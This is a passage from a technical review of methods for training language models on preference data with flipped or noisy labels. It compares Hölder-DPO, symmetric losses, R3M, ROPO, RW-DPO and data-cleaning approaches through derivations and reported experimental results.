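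The weight of zero for Dr. DPO contradicts the Hölder-DPO paper's claim that no existing variant redescends. The paper's proof divides the weight of a flipped label by the average weight of flipped labels alone. But the loss averages over the whole dataset, most of which is clean, and with that average the weight does fall to zero. The same result follows because minimising the Dr. DPO loss is the same as maximising the average of $s^{1/\beta'}$, since the logarithm doesn't change the optimum. Each label's weight is then proportional to $s^{1/\beta'}(1-s)$, which is zero at $s=0$. Hölder-DPO is therefore not the only redescending variant, though it may be the only one of these that also estimates the contamination rate.

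### How Hölder-DPO works

DPO in effect matches the model's probabilities to the data by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of distance behind maximum likelihood. Fujisawa and colleagues replace it with the Hölder divergence, a family that includes density power divergence, and choose that member. The loss they train with is

$$L(s) = -(1+\gamma)\,s^\gamma + \gamma\,s^{1+\gamma},$$

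with a default power of 2. Its pull on the margin is $\gamma(1+\gamma)\,s^\gamma(1-s)^2$. At power 2 and a margin of −4, that is 0.002, compared with 0.98 under DPO.

Density power divergence redescends only in some settings. Within a broad family of related methods, Kobayashi finds that only the γ-divergence redescends. Under density power divergence, a distant outlier loses its weight in the first term but is still one of the $n$ observations in the second, which can leave a constant effect. Two-way labels avoid this problem because each pair has its own second term, whose slope also goes to zero as $s$ approaches 0 or 1.

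After training, the method estimates the contamination rate. If training ignores the flipped labels, the model has to match only the clean part of the data, which makes up a share $1-\epsilon$ of the total. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore multiply the model's probabilities by a free factor $\xi$ and find its best value, which should be close to $1-\epsilon$. (The γ-divergence wouldn't allow this, because there the factor cancels.) Their estimator is

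$$\hat\xi = \bar s\;\frac{\sum_i s_i^{\gamma}}{\sum_i s_i^{1+\gamma}}, \qquad \hat\epsilon = 1-\hat\xi,$$

where $\bar s$ is the average probability of the recorded labels. They added $\bar s$ because the ratio alone can never be below one. If the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every flipped label 0, the estimate is exactly right. If it gives all labels the same probability, the estimate is zero, whatever the true rate. The estimate thus depends on how widely the probabilities are spread, and errors are only one possible cause of the spread.

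The last step flags the fraction $\hat\epsilon$ of labels with the lowest $s$ as flipped. Neither step needs clean validation data or gradients for individual labels, so the method takes much less compute than influence functions.

All of this assumes that flipped labels have negligible probability under the true model, meaning that their average $s^\gamma$ is close to zero. This is reasonable for near-unanimous preferences. With $\gamma = 2$ and a true split of 95/5, the average is 0.05 for flipped labels and 0.86 for the others. At 70/30, the averages are 0.21 and 0.37, so the assumption no longer holds. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* goes further and gives the true preference a probability of 1, which it describes as standard practice. This would mean that every disagreement between annotators is due to a labeling error.

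### What the loss does to a 70/30 split

Fujisawa and colleagues don't work out how their loss behaves when people honestly disagree. The following derivation is not in their paper, but it uses only their published loss. Suppose many people compare the same two responses, a share $p$ of them prefers A, and the model can give A any probability $q$. The average loss is then $p\,L(q) + (1-p)\,L(1-q)$.

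At power 1, the loss is $L(s) = s^2-2s = (1-s)^2-1$, which is squared error minus a constant. Its average is lowest at $q=p$, so if the labels split 70/30, the best prediction is also 70/30.

At power 2, the loss is $L(s) = 2s^3-3s^2$. Expanding $L(1-s)$ gives

$$L(s)+L(1-s) = -1$$

for every $s$. The average loss is then

$$(2p-1)\,L(q) - (1-p),$$

so the size of the majority only stretches and shifts the same curve. Since $L$ falls steadily from 0 at $q=0$ to −1 at $q=1$, the best value is $q=1$ for any majority, however slim. With a 70/30 split, the average loss is −0.61 at $q=0.7$ and −0.70 at $q=1$.

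For powers between 0 and 2, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1}{2-\gamma}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| Loss | Learned share, true split 55/45 | Learned share, true split 70/30 |
|---|---|---|
| Published, power 0.5 | 53.3% | 63.8% |
| Published, power 1 | 55% | 70% |
| Published, power 1.5 | 59.9% | 84.5% |
| Published, power 1.8 | 73.2% | 98.6% |
| Published, power 2 | 100% | 100% |
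| Exact divergence, any power above 0 | 55% | 70% |

At power 1.5 the log-odds double, as they do when the weight is the share of similar pairs with the same label. Above power 2, the fit can also move towards certainty in the minority label if it starts close enough to it. With a 70/30 split and power 4, this happens if A's probability starts below 40%. DPO starts at one half, so it would normally move towards the majority label.

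The distortion comes from an approximation. The second term of density power divergence covers every possible observation, which is too many to compute over all texts, so Fujisawa and colleagues average over the recorded data instead. The term $(1-s)^{1+\gamma}$ for the label that nobody recorded then drops out. They acknowledge that the approximation is coarse. But for a given pair there are only two possible labels, and the missing term is easy to compute. With it restored, the derivative of the average loss is

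$$\gamma(1+\gamma)\,(q-p)\left[q^{\gamma-1}+(1-q)^{\gamma-1}\right],$$

which is zero only at $q=p$. At power 2 the exact loss simplifies to $3(1-s)^2-1$, which is squared error again.

Restoring the term would have a drawback, because the exact divergence also preserves a split caused by labeling errors. Suppose everyone prefers A but 30% of the labels are flipped. The recorded split is again 70/30, and a model trained with the exact divergence learns 70%, while the published loss at power 2 moves the model towards the correct value of 100%. In this simple setting, the loss depends only on the recorded split, so no power can give the right result both here and when people honestly disagree.

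A real policy would probably stop well short of certainty, because it shares its parameters across many prompts, training lasts only a few epochs, and the pull toward certainty weakens as $s$ approaches 1. Its ranking of the two responses would still agree with the majority. The Hölder-DPO experiments did not measure whether a trained policy reproduces a known split, though this would be fairly easy to test.

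### Symmetric losses

A loss $\ell(m)$ is symmetric if $\ell(m)+\ell(-m)$ is the same constant $K$ for every margin. Hölder-DPO at its default power is one, with $K=-1$. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, study such losses for reward models and for policies trained in the manner of DPO. If a share $\epsilon$ of labels is flipped at random, the expected loss is

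$$(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(m)+\epsilon\,\ell(-m) = (1-2\epsilon)\,\ell(m)+\epsilon K.$$

The flips rescale the loss but don't move its minimum, so the flip rate doesn't have to be known. This explains Hölder-DPO's resistance to random flips more simply than the redescending property does, and it doesn't require flipped labels to be improbable. In the egg example, a correct label pulls with a strength of 0.23 under DPO and a flipped one with 0.77. Under Hölder-DPO at power 2, both pull with a strength of 0.19, so the more common label determines which way the model moves.

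Nishimori and colleagues prove that minimising a standard symmetric loss preserves the ranking of responses but doesn't recover the probabilities behind it. They also show that errors in one direction, such as a bias towards whichever response comes first, are equivalent to random flips at the average rate. Their losses include the sigmoid loss, $1-s$, and the ramp loss, which is linear in the margin and clipped at 0 and 1. Dr. DPO with $\beta'=1$ is minimised at the same point as the sigmoid loss, since both maximise the average of $s$.

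Their test of separate reward models used pairs of handwritten digits, with each image's digit as its reward. They trained a small image network on 10,000 pairs with labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered accuracy from 89.8 to 58.3% with the logistic loss, from 91.2 to 68.8% with the sigmoid loss, and from 92.2 to 70.8% with the ramp loss. Flipping only 10% lowered accuracy with the logistic loss by nine points, ten times the drop in Wu's language-model experiments, probably because 100 epochs gave the network time to memorise the flipped labels.

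The gains were smaller for language-model policies. Nishimori and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, and GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's responses with reference responses. The table shows win rates averaged over ten seeds.

| Method | HH-RLHF, no added flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
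| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

rDPO did no better than plain DPO even though Nishimori and colleagues gave it the true flip rate. The sigmoid loss also won without added flips, perhaps because both datasets already contain errors. A win rate can't show whether the policy has become too certain about close choices, so it doesn't measure the main cost of a symmetric loss.

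The theory assumes that the flip rate is the same for every pair. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that this is often untrue of real data. Xu and colleagues let the rate vary, and prove that with unlimited data and a correct model of the flip rate, their loss has the same minimum on flipped labels as the ordinary loss has on clean ones.

### Detecting flips that experimenters added

Fujisawa and colleagues ran their most controlled test on film reviews from IMDb. GPT2-large continued the openings of reviews, and a sentiment classifier, SiEBERT, ranked the continuations by how positive they were. After discarding pairs with nearly equal scores, they had 10,000 training pairs. They flipped between 10 and 40% of the labels and trained policies with each loss, using ten random seeds. Hölder-DPO had the highest average reward at every flip rate.

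Its estimate of the contamination rate was accurate up to 20% flips and then levelled off. The results below are for 40% flips. Precision is the share of flagged labels that were truly flipped, so flagging labels at random would give a precision of 0.40. The last column is precision multiplied by the estimated rate and divided by the true rate.

| Power | Average reward | Estimated contamination | Precision | Share of flips found |
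|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 86% |

At the default power of 2, nearly all the flagged labels were flipped, but the method missed almost half of the flips. Removing the flagged labels would lower the contamination rate only from 40% to about 24%. A power of 6 would lower it to about 10%, but would also discard roughly 690 of the 6,000 correct labels instead of 170.

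Power 1, the only setting in the table at which the published loss preserves genuine splits, was the worst at finding flips and produced the lowest reward. The derivation suggests that this is because, with 40% of the labels flipped, a loss that preserves the recorded split trains the model toward probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so correct and flipped labels get similar probabilities. Higher powers widen the gap. This is harmless on this dataset because the classifier's ranking determines every label, so there is no genuine disagreement to erase.

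The second test used Golden HH, a version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses. The team flipped the labels on up to 40% of its 42,500 training pairs. They trained policies from Qwen-2.5-1.5B and from Phi-2, which has 2.8 billion parameters, and used a small model from the GPT-4 family to compare the policies' responses with GPT-4's. Hölder-DPO had the highest win rate with both models, and with Phi-2 it was the only method to exceed 50%. Fujisawa and colleagues describe its detection of flips as nearly perfect, but detection is unusually easy on this dataset because a model can learn to recognise GPT-4's style and flag any label against it.

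A third test, on the multilingual dialogues of OASST1, covered larger models but not detection. With 40% of the labels flipped, the win rates were:

| Method | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

The two redescending losses came first and second with both models. Hölder-DPO led Dr. DPO by a little under three points.

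### The flagged labels in Anthropic's data

Fujisawa and colleagues also applied the method to HH-RLHF with no added flips, using Phi-2, and estimated a contamination rate of about 25%. They see this as consistent with earlier reports of heavy noise in the dataset, but the estimator also counts disagreement among annotators as contamination. On error-free data with a 70/30 split on every pair, the estimate would be 13.5% if the model matched the split exactly and 30% if it was certain of the majority choice. An estimate of 25% could therefore come largely from close choices on which reasonable people differ.

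Removing the flagged labels raised the win rate of every method tested. Plain DPO on the reduced dataset beat Hölder-DPO on the full dataset, so Hölder-DPO may be more useful for filtering data than for training the final policy.

Fujisawa and colleagues read through the removed pairs and found that many had prompts a model should refuse. They print two examples but don't say how many there were. In one, a user asks how to snort cocaine before a party, and in the other, where to hide a camera or tracker among someone's belongings. Both responses in each pair go along with the request, and the annotator preferred the one that gave slightly less help. They regard these labels as flipped because the more informative response is more helpful.

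That reading is doubtful, because the dataset covers harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and an annotator choosing between two bad responses could sensibly pick the less harmful one. If so, the method flagged correct safety labels because they conflict with the preference for informative answers that prevails elsewhere in the data. Losing these labels would hardly change a win rate averaged over all prompts.

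Fujisawa and colleagues write that their method takes the majority opinion in the training data as the target and treats minority opinions as noise. They consider this approach inappropriate for deliberation and forming opinions, but often reasonable for removing toxicity, where they expect most people to share the same standard. People may well share a standard about cocaine and hidden cameras too, but prompts about these subjects can still be so rare in a dataset that labels reflecting that standard look like errors.

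## Giving every comparison its own weight

Hölder-DPO applies the same function of the model's probability to every label. Other methods estimate a separate number for each preference pair and use it to shift the pair's margin, discard the pair or reverse its label. Most pairs have only one label, which provides very little evidence for estimating that number. In R3M, ROPO and RW-DPO, the fitted margins determine all the numbers, so these methods are less flexible than they look and closely resemble the M-estimators in ordinary regression.

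### Shifting a margin or discarding a pair

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a shift $\delta$ to each margin. Their method, R3M, chooses the shifts and the model together to minimise the average of

$$-\log\sigma(m+\delta) + \lambda|\delta|.$$

A positive shift makes a contradicted label look more probable, so the scores have less reason to change. The penalty, with a strength $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, keeps most shifts at zero. For a given margin, the best shift is

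$$\delta = \max\left\{\log\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}-1\right) - m,\; 0\right\}.$$

When the shift is positive, the label's pull on the margin is $\lambda$. R3M therefore caps every pull at $\lambda$ and leaves weaker pulls unchanged, which is Huber's rule applied to a two-way choice. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the flipped label in the egg example has a pull of 0.5 instead of 0.77, while the correct label's pull stays at 0.23. A label to which the model assigns almost no probability still has a pull of $\lambda$.

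Bukharin and colleagues prove that the reward R3M learns converges to the true one if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. But the theorem uses a penalty equivalent to $\lambda = 1$ in the formula above, and at that strength any nonzero shift adds more to the penalty than it removes from the loss. All the estimated shifts are therefore zero. This reduces R3M to ordinary Bradley-Terry training, so the theorem doesn't show that R3M can find the corrupted labels.

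In experiments with weaker penalties, Bukharin and colleagues trained separate reward models for three simulated robots, and R3M beat ordinary training in all but one of 27 settings. They also trained DPO policies from Llama-2-7B without adding any label flips. R3M raised the win rate against the starting model from 59.9 to 64.1% on HH-RLHF dialogues and from 57.7 to 62.1% on Reddit summaries. It gave a positive shift to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs. These shares depend on the chosen penalty, so they are poor estimates of the contamination rate.

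*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy with a weight between 0 and 1 for each pair and fixes the sum of the weights in advance. The total loss is then lowest when the pairs with the smallest losses get full weight and the rest get none. Much like least trimmed squares, ROPO therefore discards a set share of the pairs (20% by default), and it can't reverse a label. Its loss is mostly the symmetric sigmoid loss, with a small part of the DPO loss to keep the learned preferences from becoming too certain.

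With 40% of labels flipped, a Mistral-7B policy trained with ROPO on Reddit summaries had a win rate of 75.8%, compared with 49.6% for DPO. An ablation by Liang and colleagues on UltraFeedback, also with 40% flips, suggests that the change in loss helped more than filtering, which they call the most effective part of the method. Changing the loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, and filtering added another 1.7 points.

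The ROPO paper also warns that filtering can remove important prompts, such as one meant to reduce occupational discrimination, just because their labels are wrong. ROPO therefore generates new responses to the discarded prompts and treats an original response as better than a new one. This keeps the prompt in the training data but loses the annotator's judgement about which of the two original responses was better.

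### A weight that can reverse a label

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, introduce RW-DPO, which trains a policy and gives each pair a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If $s = \sigma(m)$ is the model's probability for the recorded label, RW-DPO takes the chance of recording that label to be

$$w\,s + (1-w)(1-s).$$

This is the flip model of Xu and colleagues with $\varepsilon = 1-w$, except that RW-DPO estimates a weight for each pair separately instead of predicting it from the pair's features. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary DPO loss. At a weight of one half, the formula gives one half whatever the model predicts, so the label has no effect. At a weight of 0, the policy trains on the opposite label. When the model favors neither response, the gradient is $2w-1$ times the ordinary DPO gradient, so a weight of 0.75 halves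 it.

Without a penalty, the best weight would be 1 for every label the model agrees with and 0 for every label it contradicts, and the model would simply confirm its own opinions. Luo and colleagues therefore penalise $u = -\log w$, which is zero for a fully trusted label:

$$\varrho(u) = \begin{cases} \lambda u - \dfrac{u^2}{2a} & u \le a\lambda \\[2mm] \dfrac{a\lambda^2}{2} & u > a\lambda. \end{cases}$$

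The penalty is steepest near a weight of 1, so a mild disagreement isn't enough to lower the weight. The penalty flattens as the weight falls, and below the saturation weight $w_{\text{sat}} = e^{-a\lambda}$ any further reduction adds no penalty. A full reversal therefore has a finite penalty, whereas R3M's penalty keeps growing with the size of the shift.

The best weight under this penalty has no simple formula, so RW-DPO replaces the penalty with its tangent at the current weight. The slope of the tangent is $k = \max(0,\ \lambda + \tfrac1a\log w)$. Let $g = 2s-1$ measure agreement, from −1 for complete contradiction to 1 for complete agreement. The updated weight is

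$$w_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} 1 & g \ge 0 \\[1mm] \min\left\{1,\ \dfrac{k\,(1-g)}{2|g|\,(1+k)}\right\} & g < 0 < k \\[3mm] 0 & g < 0,\ k = 0. \end{cases}$$

The method starts with ordinary DPO training, then alternates between updating the weights and training the policy with them. A lower weight reduces the slope, which can lower the weight again at the next update.

Margins grow as a policy trains, so a fixed penalty on raw margins would affect more and more labels. RW-DPO divides each margin by the usual robust scale, based on the MAD of all the margins, and computes $g$ from this standardised margin $z$. It doesn't subtract the median, so a negative value still means the model's ranking contradicts the label. The policy still trains on raw margins. A developer sets a cut $c$, which fixes the penalty through $\lambda = e^c - 1$. A label starts to lose weight when $z$ falls below $-c$.

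The table shows where repeated updates end under two of the settings that Luo and colleagues use.

| Standardised margin | Language-model setting ($c$ = 0.85, $w_{\text{sat}}$ = 0.005) | Flip-recovery setting ($c$ = 1, $w_{\text{sat}}$ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| −2 | 0.64 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.55 | 0 |

In the language-model setting, the weight never falls below 0.54, so RW-DPO never reverses a label, however strongly the model's prediction contradicts it. But when the raw margin is near zero, a label with a weight of 0.54 has only 8% of its normal effect on training.

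### What one label can reveal

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any method can spot flips. Suppose someone knows the true margin $d$ between two responses, and a label is equally likely to be flipped or unflipped. The best rule is to call the label flipped if it contradicts the margin. This rule fails whenever the annotator's original choice went against the margin, because an unflipped label then looks flipped and a flipped one looks fine. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the error rate is

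$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}},$$

which is 27% at a margin of 1 and 4.7% at a margin of 3.

Real flip rates are usually below one half. Flagging then has to produce fewer errors than flagging nothing, which has an error rate equal to the flip rate. If 10% of labels are flipped, flagging contradicted labels reduces total errors only at margins above 2.2. RW-DPO can't apply such a threshold directly because standardising the margins removes their absolute size. A standardised margin of −2 could come from a close choice or a nearly unanimous one.

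Finding every flip is harder because errors add up across the dataset. With $n$ pairs at margin $d$, the best rule makes about $n e^{-|d|}$ mistakes, so it expects fewer than one only when $|d|$ exceeds $\log n$. For the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF, $\log n$ is 12, a margin at which about six people in a million would choose the other response. At a margin of 3, the rule would get all of even 100 labels right less than 1% of the time. If a fixed share of pairs have margins below some value, the chance of finding every flip without error goes to zero as the dataset grows. These results apply to a single annotation per pair, and repeated annotations could do better.

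Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO can still recover nearly all flips when a fixed share of the labels is flipped, but their setting is much simpler than a language model. The margin is a weighted sum of a fixed number of bounded features, each label is either fully reliable or reversed, and few pairs are close to ties. The cut shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. True margins must also grow faster than $\log n$, so people would have to become ever more decisive as the dataset grows, which collecting more data doesn't cause in real annotators.

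The theorem also assumes that the initial fit points in nearly the right direction. Luo and colleagues expect but don't prove that ordinary DPO achieves this when flips are independent of the features and the features are distributed symmetrically. A minority of flips can break the assumption. Suppose annotators should judge accuracy but favour the longer answer whenever the more accurate one is shorter. The flips are then masked, as the giant stars were, because every label fits a preference for length. DPO learns that preference, and RW-DPO stays near it because few labels contradict it.

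None of the reported settings satisfies the theorem's condition on the cut. A related result covers the flip-recovery setting, but neither result covers the setting used for the language model.

### Better win rates without finding the flips

Luo and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with 2,000 or 8,000 pairs and 10 or 50 features. They tuned every method on validation pairs with clean labels, which a developer often won't have. The table shows the error in the fitted coefficients, relative to the size of the true ones, when labels are flipped at random.

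| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.364 | 0.563 | 0.728 |
| rDPO | 0.219 | 0.303 | 0.436 |
| Likelihood with one flip rate for all pairs | 0.212 | 0.289 | 0.404 |
| Penalised shifts, as in R3M | 0.252 | 0.302 | 0.406 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.222 | 0.300 | 0.424 |
| RW-DPO | 0.227 | 0.285 | 0.398 |

RW-DPO had the lowest error when 20% or 30% of the labels were flipped, but not at 10%, and a likelihood with a single flip rate did almost as well. Nearly all the improvement over DPO was in the size of the coefficients, while their direction, which determines how the model ranks responses, hardly changed. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the angle between the fitted and true coefficients was 0.378 radians for RW-DPO and 0.383 for DPO.

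Individual weights helped more when the flips were obvious. When only labels with true margins of 3.5 or more were flipped, RW-DPO reduced the weight of 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the clean ones. Penalised shifts caught 99% of the flips but also flagged 35% of the clean labels. Discarding the least probable labels, much as ROPO does, caught 94% of the flips and removed only 0.4% of the clean labels, so using intermediate weights or reversing labels gave little advantage in detection. In the flip-recovery setting, RW-DPO reversed 56% of these flips, and 99% of its reversals were correct.

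The language-model test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs for two epochs with three random seeds. A separate reward model compared each policy's responses with those of a DPO policy trained without added flips, so a 50% win rate means equal quality.

| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
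| cDPO | Not tested | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | Not tested | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO's win rate didn't fall as the flip rate rose, and at every flip rate it was higher than that of DPO trained without added flips. But the method found only 30 to 31% of the flips, and it also reduced the weight of 11 to 13% of the unflipped labels. At a 30% flip rate, only half of the labels it down-weighted were flipped. Discarding all of those labels would have lowered the flip rate only to about 26%, and plain DPO had a win rate of only 41.7% even at a 20% flip rate. Finding flips therefore can't explain most of the gain.

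The PLC-DPO results support this conclusion. PLC-DPO mixes the loss for each recorded label with losses for the reversed label and for a tie. Its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance would predict, yet it matched RW-DPO's win rate. Both methods also lowered accuracy on held-out clean pairs. With 30% of pairs flipped, accuracy was 65.3% for DPO, 61.2% for RW-DPO and 61.0% for PLC-DPO. cDPO had the highest accuracy, 66.9%, but the lowest win rate.

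A likelier explanation is that both methods let the policy move further from the reference model. Labels that contradict the policy, whether right or wrong, keep its margins small, and giving these labels less weight lets the margins grow. This could also explain why RW-DPO reached 48.8% after one epoch without any added flips, compared with 37.8% for DPO. Comparing RW-DPO with plain DPO at a smaller $\beta$ would help test this.

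### Looking beyond the margin

Three methods from 2026 use other information. Pan and colleagues use optimal transport, which matches labels to predictions in SelectiveRM. Qu, Li and Yuan check whether a policy keeps its preferences when a prompt is reworded (*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, 2026). Driss, Frick and colleagues choose the weights that most improve a reward model on a trusted target dataset (*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, 2026).

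| Work | Model trained | What supplies the weight | Data needed besides noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Reward model, on ratings of single responses | Agreement with predictions for the same or similar responses | Embeddings from an existing reward model |
| Qu and colleagues | Policy | A small network, trained to make preferences consistent across rewritten prompts | Machine-translated prompts |
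| Driss and colleagues | Reward model, on pairs | Effect of each pair on the target loss | Trusted pairs from the target domain |

In this group, only SelectiveRM uses something close to a density, because its matching cost includes distances between embeddings. R3M, ROPO and RW-DPO use only agreement with the fitted model. PACMR-DPO, by Qu and colleagues, also evaluates each pair only by the policy's scores, although rewritten prompts help train the network that takes those scores as input. The target-dataset method does not estimate a density, but it can favour pairs that resemble the target data.

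SelectiveRM can match a response's label to the model's prediction for that same response, at an embedding distance of zero, so it doesn't penalise a response just for being isolated. Isolation matters when the label contradicts this prediction, because the response has no similar neighbours whose predictions might fit better. A rare but correct label is therefore safe only if the model already predicts it. Pan and colleagues found that the best share of the data to match was roughly the share of correct labels.

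On PKU-SafeRLHF, SelectiveRM had a squared error of 0.057, while the best of 15 other denoising methods had 0.062. Pan and colleagues then used the reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and from 0.217 to 0.268 on another benchmark, FFT. These are real gains, but PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset, so the test doesn't show what happens to safety labels when they are rare in the training data.

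PACMR-DPO's weight network takes the sum and difference of a pair's two implicit scores and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. To train the network, the method makes a trial update of the policy, then compares the policy's preference between the same two responses on the original prompt and on a version translated into Chinese and back. It uses only preferences in which the policy has at least 60% confidence, and adjusts the network so that later updates make the two preferences agree more often. Qu and colleagues prove that ideal weights can recover the result of training on clean labels, but the proof assumes that clean labels are also used to adjust the network, and PACMR-DPO uses none.

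GPT-5.1 compared responses from Llama-2-7B, trained for one epoch, with those of a plain DPO policy. The table also includes a simpler version that uses the policy's probability of the label as a fixed weight.

| Dataset and flip rate | Win rate, PACMR-DPO | Win rate, fixed weight | Mean weight, unflipped | Mean weight, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 20% | 61.6% | 55.0% | 0.72 | 0.33 |
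| Reddit summaries, 30% | 61.1% | 61.5% | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Reddit summaries, 40% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| HH-RLHF, 20% | 65.1% | 62.6% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| HH-RLHF, 30% | 74.0% | 63.9% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| HH-RLHF, 40% | 40.6% | 37.5% | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Ties don't count as wins, so even a 40.6% win rate was higher than the loss rate. The network separated flipped from unflipped labels fairly well on summaries with 20% of labels flipped, but hardly at all on HH-RLHF with 40% flipped. Supervising the same network with clean preference labels instead of rewritten prompts gave similar or worse results in most settings. Qu and colleagues suggest that their small clean set may not have represented the full range of preferences.

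A policy can also be consistent without being correct. One that always prefers the longer response would pass the test perfectly, because translating a prompt doesn't change the length of either response. The method is therefore better suited to erratic errors than to a bias the policy has already learned.

Driss and colleagues train a reward model on weighted pairs, measure its loss on the target dataset, and compute how a small change in each training weight would have changed that loss. This derivative through the training process is called a metagradient. They use it to adjust the weights, rather than checking whether each label agrees with the model, and then repeat the process. The weights can rise above 1 but can't go below 0, so the method can emphasise a pair or discard it but not reverse its label.

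In the main test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 155,577 human preferences from Arena, a site where users compare AI responses. The target was 6,796 pairs on mathematics, science and coding. On separate test pairs from the same domain, weighting lowered the loss from 0.663 to 0.557. Always predicting even odds would give a loss of 0.693. In another test, they mixed in data that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. The weights of these pairs fell during training, and weighting restored the performance lost by adding them in almost all cases.

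Trusted pairs could also serve as ordinary training data. With the total number of trusted pairs fixed, Driss and colleagues got the best results by using 250 of them to learn the weights and training directly on the rest.

Learning a separate weight for every pair takes a lot of computation, and the weights can't be applied to new data, so the researchers also tried a linear function of text embeddings with 4,609 parameters. It performed about as well as separate weights. A function learned with the small model also improved reward models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, including when it weighted training pairs it had not seen. The function takes the embeddings of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response in that order, so flipping a label changes its output. But it measures the difference between the responses along the same direction for every prompt, so it may detect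 unhelpful kinds of data more easily than individual flipped labels.

This method can give a correct label a low weight. A preference about poetry, for example, may contribute nothing to a target set of mathematics problems, and its weight can fall to zero. The same could happen to a safety preference if the target set contains no similar prompts.

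## What happens when flagged preference labels are removed

A weight of zero removes a pair from training. Developers can get the same effect by deleting suspect pairs beforehand and training with an ordinary loss. But a better score after deletion doesn't prove that the deleted labels were wrong, and researchers checked the labels directly in only a few experiments.

### Comparing thirteen cleaning methods

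In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. After each cleaning, they trained Llama-3-8B to imitate the remaining preferred responses and then applied DPO, so the results concern policies rather than reward models.

One detector uses GPT-4o to score both responses and flags the pair if the rejected response scores higher. The reward-gap detector trains eight models on the dataset, averages their margins and flags the pairs with the lowest averages, up to a set share. The committee of six public reward models flags a pair if all of them, or more than half, score the rejected response higher. Yeh and Li then either removed the flagged pairs or flipped their labels. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave the policies' responses.

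| Detector and treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Whole committee, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Whole committee, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
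| Committee majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs beat flipping labels in 13 of the 16 comparisons. Flipping helps only if the annotator picked the wrong response, and many flagged pairs have other problems. When Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee majority had flagged, they found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings and requests for product descriptions without any product data. Some of the flagged labels were correct, and flipping made them wrong.

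Removing the pairs flagged by the committee majority was the only one of the 13 methods that raised the average score on all four datasets. It also raised the score in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training method, including all four that used rDPO, which already corrects for random label flips.

It is less clear that these gains come from removing wrong labels. Reward models chose the labels to keep and another reward model scored the results, so any bias they share would look like an improvement. Oddly, removing the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs that all six models contradicted nearly halved the score, but removing those same pairs plus others raised it by a third. Yeh and Li don't explain this or report how much scores vary between training runs.

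A method that ignores the labels also raised the score on HH-RLHF, from 6.00 to 6.72. It keeps only the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags, less than 4% of the dataset.

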